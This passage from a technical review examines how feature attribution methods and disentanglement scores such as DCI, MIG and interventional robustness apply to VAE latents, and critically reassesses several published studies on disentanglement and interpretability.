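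For other models whose output is a probability, Pinsker's inequality implies that the two versions of $v(S)$ differ by at most $\sqrt{TC/2}$ on average over the data, where $TC$ is the total correlation. A Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.1 has a total correlation of 0.005 nats, so the limit is 0.05. With ρ = 0.8 the limit is 0.51, which guarantees very little. Because the limit applies to the average, the difference can still be large for a few unusual images.

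The total correlation in this limit refers to the values being explained, usually the encoder's means. Researchers have to measure it separately because most training penalties act on the sampled latents instead. Checking correlations isn't enough, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, the sine and cosine of a rotation can be uncorrelated, but marginal filling may combine a sine of 1 with a cosine of 1, which is impossible for any angle.

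### Decision trees and their importance scores

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of tests on its inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the prediction is 1. If the first input is 0, the prediction is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. A reader can see from the tree that when both inputs are 1, the second doesn't matter.

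The Shapley values for that case suggest the reverse. The average prediction over the four combinations is 0.75. It is 1 given the first input, 1.25 given the second, and 1 given both. The first input therefore gets ½(0.25) + ½(−0.25) = 0, and the second gets ½(0.50) + ½(0) = 0.25. Because the inputs are independent, these values are the same whichever method is used to fill in the unknown inputs. Létoffé and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose a different $v(S)$, based on whether the known inputs guarantee the prediction. The original values correctly describe how each input shifts the expected output, but someone who takes zero to mean "irrelevant" will misread this model.

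Large trees are hard to read, and so are random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, so researchers summarise them with importance scores. Impurity importance measures how well the splits on an input separate the classes. If a share $p$ of the machines at some point in the tree are faulty, the impurity there is $2p(1-p)$. Suppose 50 of 100 machines are faulty, and splitting them on a latent gives one group of 50 with 45 faulty machines and another with 5. The impurity falls from 0.50 to 0.18 in both groups, a reduction of 0.32. The latent's importance is the sum of these reductions over all splits that use it, each weighted by the share of the data that reaches the split. Because the calculation uses the training data, even a column of random numbers can get some importance from splits that separate the classes by chance.

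Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error after shuffling one input's values across the examples. It works for any model and can use new data. DCI, the disentanglement score, uses importances of this general kind.

Correlated inputs make it unclear what an importance score should measure. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, compare several definitions. Suppose that the quantity to predict is voltage itself, that temperature is a second input, and that the two are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. For squared error, the definitions give the following scores:

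| Measure | Voltage | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation (half the rise in error) | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving the input out and refitting | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the variance explained | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Disentangled Feature Importance | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Refitting gives voltage only 0.36 because temperature can replace most of it. Du and colleagues consider this the right score for deciding which sensors to buy. Their own measure is meant to describe which inputs carry the predictive signal. It uses optimal transport, rather than a VAE, to convert the inputs into independent latents, then scores the latents and divides those scores among the original inputs.

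If voltage and temperature were uncorrelated, all four measures would give 1 and 0. Independent latents therefore remove much of the disagreement between definitions, but not all of it, because the definitions still treat interactions differently.

### LIME and gradient methods

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original model $f$ on each, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results, with more weight on copies close to the original. The scores are the coefficients of the $g$ that minimises

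$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $L$ is the squared difference between the two models, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee proved that a particular weighting, with no penalty, makes this regression produce Shapley values. LIME's usual weighting doesn't, so its scores need not add up to the output.

The simplest gradient method scores input $j$ by $\partial f/\partial x_j$, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. This misses inputs whose effect has levelled off. For example, if $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 2$, the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline $x'$ to the input:

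$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the example gets a score of 1, the full difference in output. The result depends on the baseline, which the user has to choose.

### Three places to apply attribution

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, explain an image classifier in two steps. They first attribute the output to concepts inside the network, then attribute each concept to pixels. The same steps can be applied to a VAE, with latents as the concepts. Attributing the decision directly to the inputs skips the latents.

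| Attribution | Example question | Claim about latents it can test |
|---|---|---|
| From inputs to a latent | Which sensor channels change latent 4? | The latent depends on the channels that its label implies |
| From latents to a decision | Does the fault detector rely on latent 4? | The decision depends on the latent |
| From inputs to a decision | Which channels caused this warning? | None, but it provides an explanation to compare with |

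Even if all the attribution for latent 4 goes to the voltage channels, the latent could represent something else computed from them, such as how much the voltage fluctuates. Raw sensor channels are usually correlated, so the choice between marginal and conditional filling matters even if the latents are independent.

Attributing a decision to latents doesn't test what the latents mean. If latent 4 is labelled "voltage" but follows temperature, a high score will correctly measure the latent's influence on the decision but wrongly attribute that influence to voltage.

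When the classifier takes images instead of latents, the decoder can connect the two. de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, keep the known latents of one image, take the rest from another, decode the mixture, and run the classifier on the result:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[f\big(\tilde x(z_S(x),\, z_{\bar S}(x'))\big)\Big]$$

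where $\tilde x$ is the decoder. They tried it on a rule that sorts dSprites images by the number of white pixels in the top half. Using the latents of a β-TCVAE, they found that the rule depended on vertical position and size and largely ignored shape, rotation and horizontal position, as it should. A map of important pixels could not have separated size from shape. On handwritten digits, one latent mixed stroke thickness with the size of the hole in a digit, and they acknowledge that such mixing can slightly corrupt the explanation.

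These values explain the classifier's output on *reconstructed* images. If the VAE discards a detail that the classifier relies on, as happened with the heartbeats studied by Patlatzoglou and colleagues, no latent's value can reflect that detail's effect. Comparing the classifier's outputs on original and reconstructed images would reveal the problem.

### Disagreement and instability

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four data sets. For an image classifier, the correlation between the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) was 0.001. The correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored larger patches of the image, was 0.90. Of the 25 data scientists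 interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. In a follow-up survey, 86% of responses either described an arbitrary way of resolving them, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way at all.

Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods tended to disagree more on data with more inputs. This favours explaining a model that has only ten latents as inputs, though they didn't test latents. Some disagreement is legitimate. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline or the way of filling in missing inputs.

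LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, so each can also give different scores from one run to the next. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeatedly used both to explain a random forest's predictions of 120 people's incomes. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP, although the two had different computing budgets. Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94%, depending on the bands, the class stayed the same but Kernel SHAP's score for age changed substantially. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed. Part of the change in scores is appropriate, since the forest received different ages.

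Rankings are much less stable when the model is retrained on correlated inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when two inputs are so alike that equally good models can rely mainly on either one. A faithful ranking puts first the input that a model relies on more, so it changes from model to model. A stable ranking stays the same across models, and a complete ranking has no ties. The proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings. They recommend averaging Shapley values over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable inputs tied.

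Independent latents avoid this particular conflict as long as the encoder stays fixed. If the encoder is retrained too, the latents themselves may change.

### An impossibility theorem for small changes

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't reliably support such predictions. Methods in this class are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus its average over a baseline. They are also linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each input gets the score it would get alone.

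When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to be $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. If a fault detector outputs 0.5 at the present voltage and 0.7 on average, the voltage's score is −0.2, whether a slightly higher voltage would raise or lower the output. The score depends on the detector's outputs at voltages far from the present one, which give no information about the local slope.

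The theorem covers any two ways the output might respond to an input near its current value. If a user tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two cases add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip. The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the immediate neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as neural networks usually are. It doesn't require correlated inputs, so the problem remains even when the latents are independent. Using a linear classifier on the latents avoids it, because most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

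This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues found similar failures in ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

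They recommend changing the input and running the model again. For ten inputs and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. An engineer can do the same with a latent by running a latent traversal, changing the latent in small steps and recording the fault detector's numerical output at each one instead of a picture.

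## How is the match between a latent and a known factor scored?

A latent traversal shows what one latent does to a picture or a fault detector, but someone has to judge whether the effect matches a factor such as size. If researchers know each factor's value for every example, as they do for dSprites, they can calculate the match instead. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) sorts the scores into three families. Some measure how well the latents predict the factors, some measure the information that latents and factors share, and some measure how the latents behave when certain factors are held fixed while others change.

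Carbonneau and colleagues also distinguish three properties that these scores can measure: whether each latent responds to only one factor, whether each factor is represented by only one latent, and whether the latents together hold enough information to recover the factors.

### DCI, step by step

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed DCI to remove the need for visual judgement. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond to the three properties above. The calculation goes as follows:

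1. Encode every example and store its latents next to its true factor values.
2. For each factor, train a predictor that estimates it from all the latents.
3. Collect the importance of each latent to each predictor in a table, with one row per latent and one column per factor.
4. Measure how concentrated each row is (disentanglement) and how concentrated each column is (completeness).
5. Measure the predictors' errors (informativeness).

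The predictor can be a random forest, in which a latent's importance is the share of splits that use it. It can also be a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, in which the importance is the size of the weight. Suppose that lassos for size and position give two latents these importances, in arbitrary units:

| | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Latent 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

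Dividing each importance by its row's total gives the shares $P_{ij}$. With $K$ factors, the disentanglement of latent $i$ is 1 minus the entropy of its shares:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

Latent 1 has an entropy of 0.47 and scores 0.53. Latent 2 has the highest possible entropy, 1, and scores 0. The overall score weights each latent by its share of the total importance in the table. Both rows add up to 1, so the weights are equal and the score is (0.53 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.27.

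The weights keep collapsed latents from lowering the score much. If a third latent had importances of 0.01 and 0.01, it would score 0, but the overall score would fall only from 0.27 to 0.26. An unweighted average would fall to 0.18.

Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of latents as the logarithm's base. Here completeness is 0.06 for size, which draws on both latents, and 0.35 for position, which draws mostly on latent 2.

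Because the logarithm's base is the number of factors, mixing two factors in one latent lowers the score less when there are more factors. A latent split equally between two factors scores 0 if those are the only factors, 0.57 if there are five and 0.77 if there are twenty. The rotated latents that mix size and position could therefore score 0.57 each on dSprites, which has five factors. A DCI that looks respectable, such as 0.57, may describe latents that each encode two factors.

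The table also includes only the factors someone recorded. If an engineer recorded voltage and speed but not temperature, a latent that mixes voltage and temperature can get a perfect score. And a random forest's importances add up to 1 for every factor, even one the forest can't predict. A network that has lost all information about shape still gets a full column of importances for it, so readers need to consider the prediction error along with the disentanglement score.

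### How much the predictor matters

Eastwood and Williams tested DCI on images of a teapot that varied in colour and viewing angle. They compared PCA, a plain VAE, a β-VAE and InfoGAN (a different type of generative network), each with ten latents. Lower errors are better.

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
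| Plain VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE, β = 6 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Switching from lasso regression to random forests raised every disentanglement score by 0.16 to 0.24 and put β-VAE ahead of the plain VAE, although the latents were the same. One cause is that several latents varied like the sine or cosine of the viewing angle, and a linear predictor can't recover the angle from them. A DCI score therefore means little unless the researcher says which predictor was used.

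With real data, researchers must also find factors to predict from the latents. Rossi (2025), in *Latent Space Interpretability for Autoencoders in Financial Crime Detection*, trained β-VAEs on account transactions from a Dutch bank. The true factors behind such data are unknown, so Rossi used the average of each input feature over the observation period. Disentanglement and completeness improved as β rose, until a very large β made the latents collapse. These scores measure how neatly the latents summarise separate input columns, so they can't show whether a latent follows something the columns don't record directly, such as money laundering.

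### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues proposed a score that needs no predictor. For each factor, the mutual information gap compares the latent that carries the most information about it with the runner-up:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{I(w_j;z_{(1)}) - I(w_j;z_{(2)})}{H(w_j)}$$

Here $w_j$ is the factor, $H(w_j)$ is its entropy, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two latents that carry the most information about it. Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally common values, so its entropy is ln 32 = 3.47 nats. If the best latent carries 2.5 nats about position and the second-best carries 0.5, the gap for position is (2.5 − 0.5)/3.47 = 0.58.

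The mutual information gap doesn't require a choice between a lasso and a random forest, and it captures any kind of dependence, including nonlinear dependence. It also penalises spreading a factor over several latents, as DCI's completeness score does but its disentanglement score does not. For example, if two latents hold the sine and cosine of a shape's rotation, each carries about the same amount of information about the rotation, so the gap for rotation is close to zero.

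The penalty for encoding one factor in two latents isn't always deserved. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a single number for an angle has to jump at the end of each full turn, while the angle's sine and cosine change smoothly. Two latents may therefore encode an angle better than one.

Rossi criticises the mutual information gap for using only the top two latents, and cites a test by Carbonneau and colleagues in which a factor encoded in two latents scored the same as one encoded in four. The gap's value also depends on the number of bins used to estimate the mutual information.

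More seriously, the gap can miss entanglement altogether. Suppose one latent takes a different value for each of the 18 combinations of three shapes and six sizes, and no other latent carries any information about either factor. That latent completely determines both shape and size, so the gap is 1 for each. Yet it is as entangled as a latent can be, and with these two factors DCI would score it 0. In this case the gap rewards only compactness, although Chen and colleagues describe it as rewarding disentanglement too.

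### Scores based on interventions

DCI and the mutual information gap both summarise a table of relations between latents and factors, as *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) notes. These relations are averages over the data, so a failure that affects only a few images hardly changes them. Suppose a latent tracks size accurately except in 1% of images, where an unusual rotation distorts its value. A random forest will still use the latent to predict size and barely use it to predict rotation, so the latent's disentanglement score will be close to 1.

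Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, designed a score to find such failures. To compute the interventional robustness score (IRS) of a latent with respect to size, they fix the size and record the latent's average value. Then they change the other factors and note the largest shift away from that average. They repeat this for every size, average the largest shifts, and compare the result with the latent's largest deviation when nothing is fixed:

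$$\text{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of the largest shifts with size fixed}}{\text{largest deviation with nothing fixed}}$$

If the average largest shift is 0.5 and the latent can deviate by 2.0 overall, the score is 0.75. A latent that depends only on size has a score of 1.

Suter and colleagues trained five networks on dSprites, each with a different method, and compared all 50 latents. The average value of one DIP-VAE latent rose almost linearly with the shape's size. That latent ranked in the top 18% by DCI-style importance but in the bottom 4% by robustness, because changing the shape's position or rotation could still change the latent's value a lot.

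The robustness and importance scores also ranked whole networks differently. β-TCVAE came first of the five for robustness (0.72) and last for importance (0.16), while DIP-VAE came first for importance (0.39) and fourth for robustness (0.43). Part of this disagreement arose because Suter and colleagues used a plain average for the importance score, without the weights of Eastwood and Williams, and β-TCVAE had only a few active latents. With one network per method, the random seed may also have affected the order.

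A worst-case score suits an engineer who needs to know whether a latent labelled "voltage" will ever mislead, but a single odd example can lower it. Computing it also requires data in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary. Suter and colleagues show how to estimate the score from recorded data, as long as the factors don't cause one another. Voltage and temperature don't meet that condition if a higher voltage heats the machine.

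IRS changes the factors and watches the encoder. Leeb and colleagues also test the decoder, which matters if someone wants to use the latents to control what the model generates. They take images that differ in only one factor, such as size, and draw values of one latent from them. They put these values into other sets of latents, decode, re-encode, and measure how much that latent has changed. If the latent encodes only position, its values barely differ among images that differ only in size, so there is almost no response. With $M_{cj}$ as the response of latent $j$ for factor $c$, their causal disentanglement score is

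$$\text{CDS} = \frac{\sum_j \max_c M_{cj}}{\sum_{c,j} M_{cj}}$$

which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. A latent that responds for one factor costs nothing, and any further response lowers the score.

In the 3D-Shapes network described earlier, DCI partly attributed size to latent 4, which mainly controls shape, but the intervention did not. CDS was higher than DCI in all eight networks tested (for example, 0.58 against 0.46). Leeb and colleagues suggest this is because DCI penalises latents for correlations that have no effect on the output. The gap also depends on the formulas. For the small table above, the CDS formula gives 0.40 and the entropy formula 0.27, so a fair comparison has to apply the same formula to both tables. CDS also can't count a change in the decoder's output that the encoder doesn't detect.

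### Does disentangling weaken the latents?

DCI uses only the encoder, so a latent can get a high score even if the decoder hardly responds to it. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, measure that response with a score they call causal effect strength (CES):

$$\text{CES}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|g(z) - g(\tilde z_i)\|^2\big]$$

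where $g$ is the decoder and $\tilde z_i$ is the same set of latents with latent $i$ set to a chosen value between −3 and 3. CES is high when changing the latent changes the pixels a lot. It contains no information about factors, so a latent that mixes size and position can have a high CES too.

Roy and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE on five data sets with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 training runs. They then compared the models' average CES and DCI within each data set. They left out VQ-VAE, which snaps its latents to a fixed list of codes and so barely responds to small changes.

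| Data set | Correlation between CES and DCI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | −0.95 | 0.014 |
| 3DShapes | −0.98 | 0.023 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| MPI3D (a robot arm) | not computed | |

They call the negative relation a trade-off and conclude that it holds in all five data sets, but their results support it in only two. On MPI3D, DCI came out infinite for several networks. Collapsed latents had rows of zeros in the importance table, so calculating their shares meant dividing zero by zero, which is undefined.

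Each correlation is computed from at most five points, one for each kind of model. On dSprites, β-VAE is an outlier (DCI 0.31, CES 5.0), while the other four models have a CES between 7.7 and 8.2. Without β-VAE, Roy and colleagues' reported averages give a correlation of only −0.42. The 3DShapes result is more robust. The published correlation matches their averages only if DIP-VAE-II is left out, but including it still gives −0.92, and the correlation is just as strong without β-VAE.

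The five models are also less varied than they appear. Roy and colleagues set all three weights of β-TCVAE to 1, which makes its objective the same as the plain VAE's. They found that FactorVAE's penalty made almost no difference on dSprites, where DCI stayed between 0.130 and 0.138 as γ rose from 10 to 80. The comparison is therefore largely between a plain VAE, β-VAE and DIP-VAE-II.

Stronger evidence comes from a test that changed only β, on dSprites with a single seed:

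| β | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| CES | 8.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

CES fell at every step and DCI mostly rose. The rise in DCI is less certain, because DCI at β = 4 ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 across the three seeds.

Roy and colleagues attribute the relation to suppression: a heavy penalty on the divergence shuts down some latents, which lowers the average CES, and the remaining latents specialise. But by their own threshold, all ten latents of the β-VAE were still active on dSprites, so suppression was partial at most. A simpler explanation is that a larger β separately aligns the latents with the factors and reduces the information they carry, which makes the decoder's pictures blurrier and less variable. If so, better disentanglement need not lower CES by any particular amount. On 3DShapes, DIP-VAE-II scored higher than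 β-VAE on both DCI (0.87 against 0.81) and CES (19.5 against 18.8).

The choice of score also affected which model looked best. On 3DShapes, DIP-VAE-II led on DCI, but its mutual information gap was 0.09, about half of β-VAE's 0.17. Carbonneau and colleagues report a similar pattern from an earlier comparison of six scores. Five of the scores agreed well on dSprites but only mildly on more realistic data.

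### Disentanglement and "interpretability" in recommendation models

If disentanglement makes latents interpretable, networks with higher scores should be easier to interpret. Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, tested this on models that learn people's tastes from the items they have rated. They compared five models that give each user a set of latents:

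- PureSVD, a plain matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of users and items by the product of two much smaller tables
- MultiDAE, an autoencoder trained on inputs with added noise
- MultiVAE, a VAE for recommendations
- β-VAE
- MacridVAE, a VAE designed to separate users' different intentions

The baseline was a sixth model, which recommends the most popular items to everyone. The models were tested on ratings of CDs on Amazon, films on MovieLens, businesses on Yelp and children's books on GoodReads. Each dataset had between 6,040 and 117,293 users.

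These data sets have no true factors, so Dervishaj and colleagues constructed some. For three of the data sets, they grouped the 100 most popular tags into 20 clusters, and counted a user as belonging to a cluster if at least half of the user's items did. For GoodReads, they used the names of readers' shelves, after merging similar ones by hand. They then trained boosted decision trees to predict membership of each cluster from the latents, and computed DCI from the importance of each latent in those predictions.

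They first tried to reproduce the disentanglement scores that Nema, Karatzoglou and Radlinski had published in 2021, and failed:

| Model | MovieLens, published | MovieLens, repeated | GoodReads, published | GoodReads, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDAE | 0.381 | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.131 |
| MultiVAE | 0.361 | 0.186 | 0.308 | 0.138 |
| β-VAE | 0.745 | 0.188 | 0.484 | 0.105 |

In Dervishaj and colleagues' results, β-VAE lost the clear lead it had in the originally published ones. Trying logistic regression and random forests as classifiers didn't close the gap between the two sets of results, and the original authors did not release their code. Some differences may come from the constructed factors, which depend on thresholds and on manual choices about shelves. Dervishaj and colleagues also tuned the number of latents instead of fixing it, and treated low ratings as a sign of interest.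 One of their tables gives 0.188 for β-VAE on MovieLens, but another gives 0.131 and lists 0.188 for Yelp.

Their comparison of all five models gave these disentanglement scores, averaged over five seeds:

| Data set | PureSVD | MultiDAE | MultiVAE | β-VAE | MacridVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CDs | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| MovieLens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Yelp | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
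| GoodReads | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

PureSVD, which has no penalty to encourage disentanglement, scored highest on two of the four data sets and had the highest completeness on all four. β-VAE scored lowest on three. MacridVAE made the best recommendations overall. Disentanglement had no consistent relation to recommendation quality.

All of these scores are low. With 20 factors, a latent that is equally important for eight of them scores about 0.31, so even PureSVD's 0.30 on Yelp is far from one factor per latent. The models had between 2 and 20 latents, and any model with fewer latents than factors has to use some latents for more than one factor. The study therefore compares degrees of entanglement, and no model in it has latents that come close to matching single factors.

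To measure interpretability, Dervishaj and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to the same classifiers. For each cluster, they averaged the absolute scores of each latent over all users, which gives another table of latents and factors. They scaled the columns and averaged the Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of columns. The divergence is 0 when two factors rely on the same latents in the same proportions, and 1 when they rely on entirely different latents. They call the results SHAP-global and LIME-global.

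These measures correlated strongly with disentanglement and completeness, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.95 within data sets and within models. Dervishaj and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is closely related to interpretability.

The two measures are correlated, but much of the correlation follows from how they were built. DCI's importances and the SHAP and LIME scores all describe the same boosted trees. If the trees for horror films mostly split on latent 3, that latent will usually have a high importance and high SHAP values for horror films, whether or not anyone can say what that latent means. If the trees have picked up a chance pattern, the importances and the SHAP and LIME scores will all reflect it.

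The formulas also give high scores to nearly the same arrangement. Disentanglement and the divergence are both 1 if each latent serves one factor, and both 0 if every latent serves all factors equally. For the small table at the start of this section, disentanglement is 0.27 and the divergence is 0.18. A strong correlation mainly confirms that tree importance and SHAP tend to pick out the same latents as the ones a classifier uses. This is a useful check on the importances, but it is not a test of interpretability, and the study had no human participants.

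Dervishaj and colleagues also describe MacridVAE's latents as the most interpretable and take this as support for its designers' claim that people can understand them. MacridVAE had the highest LIME-global and SHAP-global scores on Amazon and GoodReads, but it had the lowest LIME-global score of the five on Yelp and the second-lowest SHAP-global score on MovieLens.

### What an independent check would need

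An independent check needs a measure of interpretability that doesn't come from the classifiers behind the disentanglement score. The easiest option is a latent traversal for users outside the training data. If the importances link latent 3 to horror films, raising it should make the model recommend more horror films and no more of anything else.

To test whether people understand the latents, researchers have to give them a task with right answers. One group could label each latent after looking at users with high and low values. A second group, which has seen only the labels, could then choose which latent to change to get more horror films, or predict which of two films the model will recommend to a new user. The researchers would compare the second group's accuracy with that of people given the same labels in shuffled order.

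The comparison with disentanglement would also need many more than five models, or one unusual model could produce the whole correlation, as β-VAE nearly did on dSprites. Models that differ in disentanglement usually differ in other ways too, such as how many latents they use and how well they fit the data. To avoid this problem, a researcher can rotate the well-aligned latents of one trained model and undo the rotation just before the decoder, which lowers the disentanglement score but leaves the recommendations unchanged. If people still do better with the original latents, the alignment itself must be helping them.

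## Do the inputs linked to a latent reveal what it means?

One way to look for a latent's meaning is to attribute its value to the model's inputs. If one latent depended only on the pixels of a person's hair and another only on the background, those pixels would suggest a label for each latent. Disentangled VAEs seem well suited to this approach because each latent should respond to a different factor, but it works only if different factors also involve different inputs.

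### Pixel maps from 240 networks

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, tested this on MNIST digits and dSprites. For each data set, they trained 120 networks, 20 for each combination of model type (β-VAE or β-TCVAE) and β (1, 5 or 10). The networks had three latents for MNIST and six for dSprites.

They scored the pixels with Gradient SHAP, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages the gradient over noisy points between the baseline and the real image. The baseline $\bar x$ was a black image, and each pixel's score is its average gradient times $x_i - \bar x_i$. This gives one map of pixel scores per latent for every image. They correlated the scores of each pair of latents across pixels and test images, then averaged the correlations over all pairs. They expected a low average if the latents depend on different parts of the image.

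If a larger β gave each latent its own pixels, this average would fall as β rose. It fell only slightly on MNIST (Spearman rank correlation with β of −0.15) and rose on dSprites (0.43). If each correlation covers all 120 networks, values between −0.18 and 0.18 could easily be due to chance, so the MNIST trend may not be real, but the dSprites trend almost certainly is.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also looked at individual maps from the network with the lowest average correlation on each data set. In the dSprites network, one latent's map covered the interior of a square in one image but only the edges of a similar square in another. An MNIST latent responded strongly to one digit and hardly at all to a similar one. In both networks, several latents sometimes focused on the same part of an image. The dSprites network was a β-TCVAE with β = 1, which has the same objective as a plain VAE, so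 the most distinct dSprites maps came from a network with no extra penalty on dependence.

### Why different factors can share pixels

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the dSprites result by pointing out that a network can read both position and size from a shape's edges. Suppose a square's left edge is at column 20 and its right edge at column 30:

| | Left edge | Right edge | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
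| Original square | 20 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Moved right by 2 | 22 | 32 | 27 | 10 |
| Widened by 4 | 18 | 32 | 25 | 14 |

A square's centre is half the sum of its left and right edge positions, and its width is the difference between them. The right edge alone can't distinguish a square that has moved from one that has widened. A position latent and a width latent must therefore both depend on the two edges. They differ only in how they combine the edge positions, which a map of important pixels doesn't show.

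This explains why the correlation needn't fall, but not why it rose. The rise may be partly due to collapsed latents. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so a latent that barely responds to the image counts as much as an active one. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that one latent in their dSprites network is nearly inactive, yet its map could still correlate with the others.

They also measured how evenly each pixel's importance is spread over the latents. For each pixel, they divided the absolute scores by their total and computed the entropy of these shares. With six latents, the entropy ranges from 0 if only one uses the pixel to ln 6 = 1.79 if all use it equally. Average entropy fell as β rose, with rank correlations of −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites, but it stayed fairly close to its maximum.

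A larger β concentrated each pixel's importance in fewer latents. The latents may have specialised, but collapse alone would have the same effect, because a collapsed latent has low scores everywhere. Repeating both measurements with only the informative latents would tell the two explanations apart.

A black baseline causes two further problems for the correlation measure. Since $x_i - \bar x_i$ is zero for every black pixel, the black pixels around a shape get no importance, even though they also help to determine its position. All the importance falls on the white shape, which limits how different two latents' maps can be.

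The other problem is that a latent's sign is arbitrary. Reversing it and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the VAE's objective unchanged but reverses the sign of every pixel score, and the correlation formula uses signed scores. If three latents have maps that are identical apart from sign, their average correlation is 1 when the signs agree and −1/3 when one is reversed, although all three use the same pixels. A low average is therefore weak evidence that latents use different pixels.

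### What the pixel maps rule out

The experiment is good evidence against labelling latents by their pixel maps. The maps were hard to interpret even in the networks chosen for having distinct ones, and raising β did not reliably help. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that disentanglement may be the wrong approach for identifying latents this way, and suggest adding a preference for readable maps to the training objective.

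The confusing maps are not evidence that the latents fail to track factors. A latent that encoded horizontal position perfectly would still have a confusing map, because its important pixels would move with the shape. The study didn't compare the latents with the factors that dSprites lists for every image. It also computed no disentanglement scores and used β as the measure of disentanglement, although networks with the same β can differ widely in such scores depending on the random seed.

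Crabbé and van der Schaar's main proposal is a single map for all the latents together. It attributes the following quantity to the pixels of an image $x$:

$$g_x(\tilde x) = \sum_j \mu_j(x)\,\mu_j(\tilde x)$$

Here $x$ stays fixed while $\tilde x$ varies. Rotating the latents provably leaves this map unchanged. A pair of latents that encode size and position separately therefore has the same combined map as the rotated pair $u_1$ and $u_2$, each of which mixes the two. The map can show which pixels matter to the encoder as a whole, but not whether any single latent has a meaning of its own.

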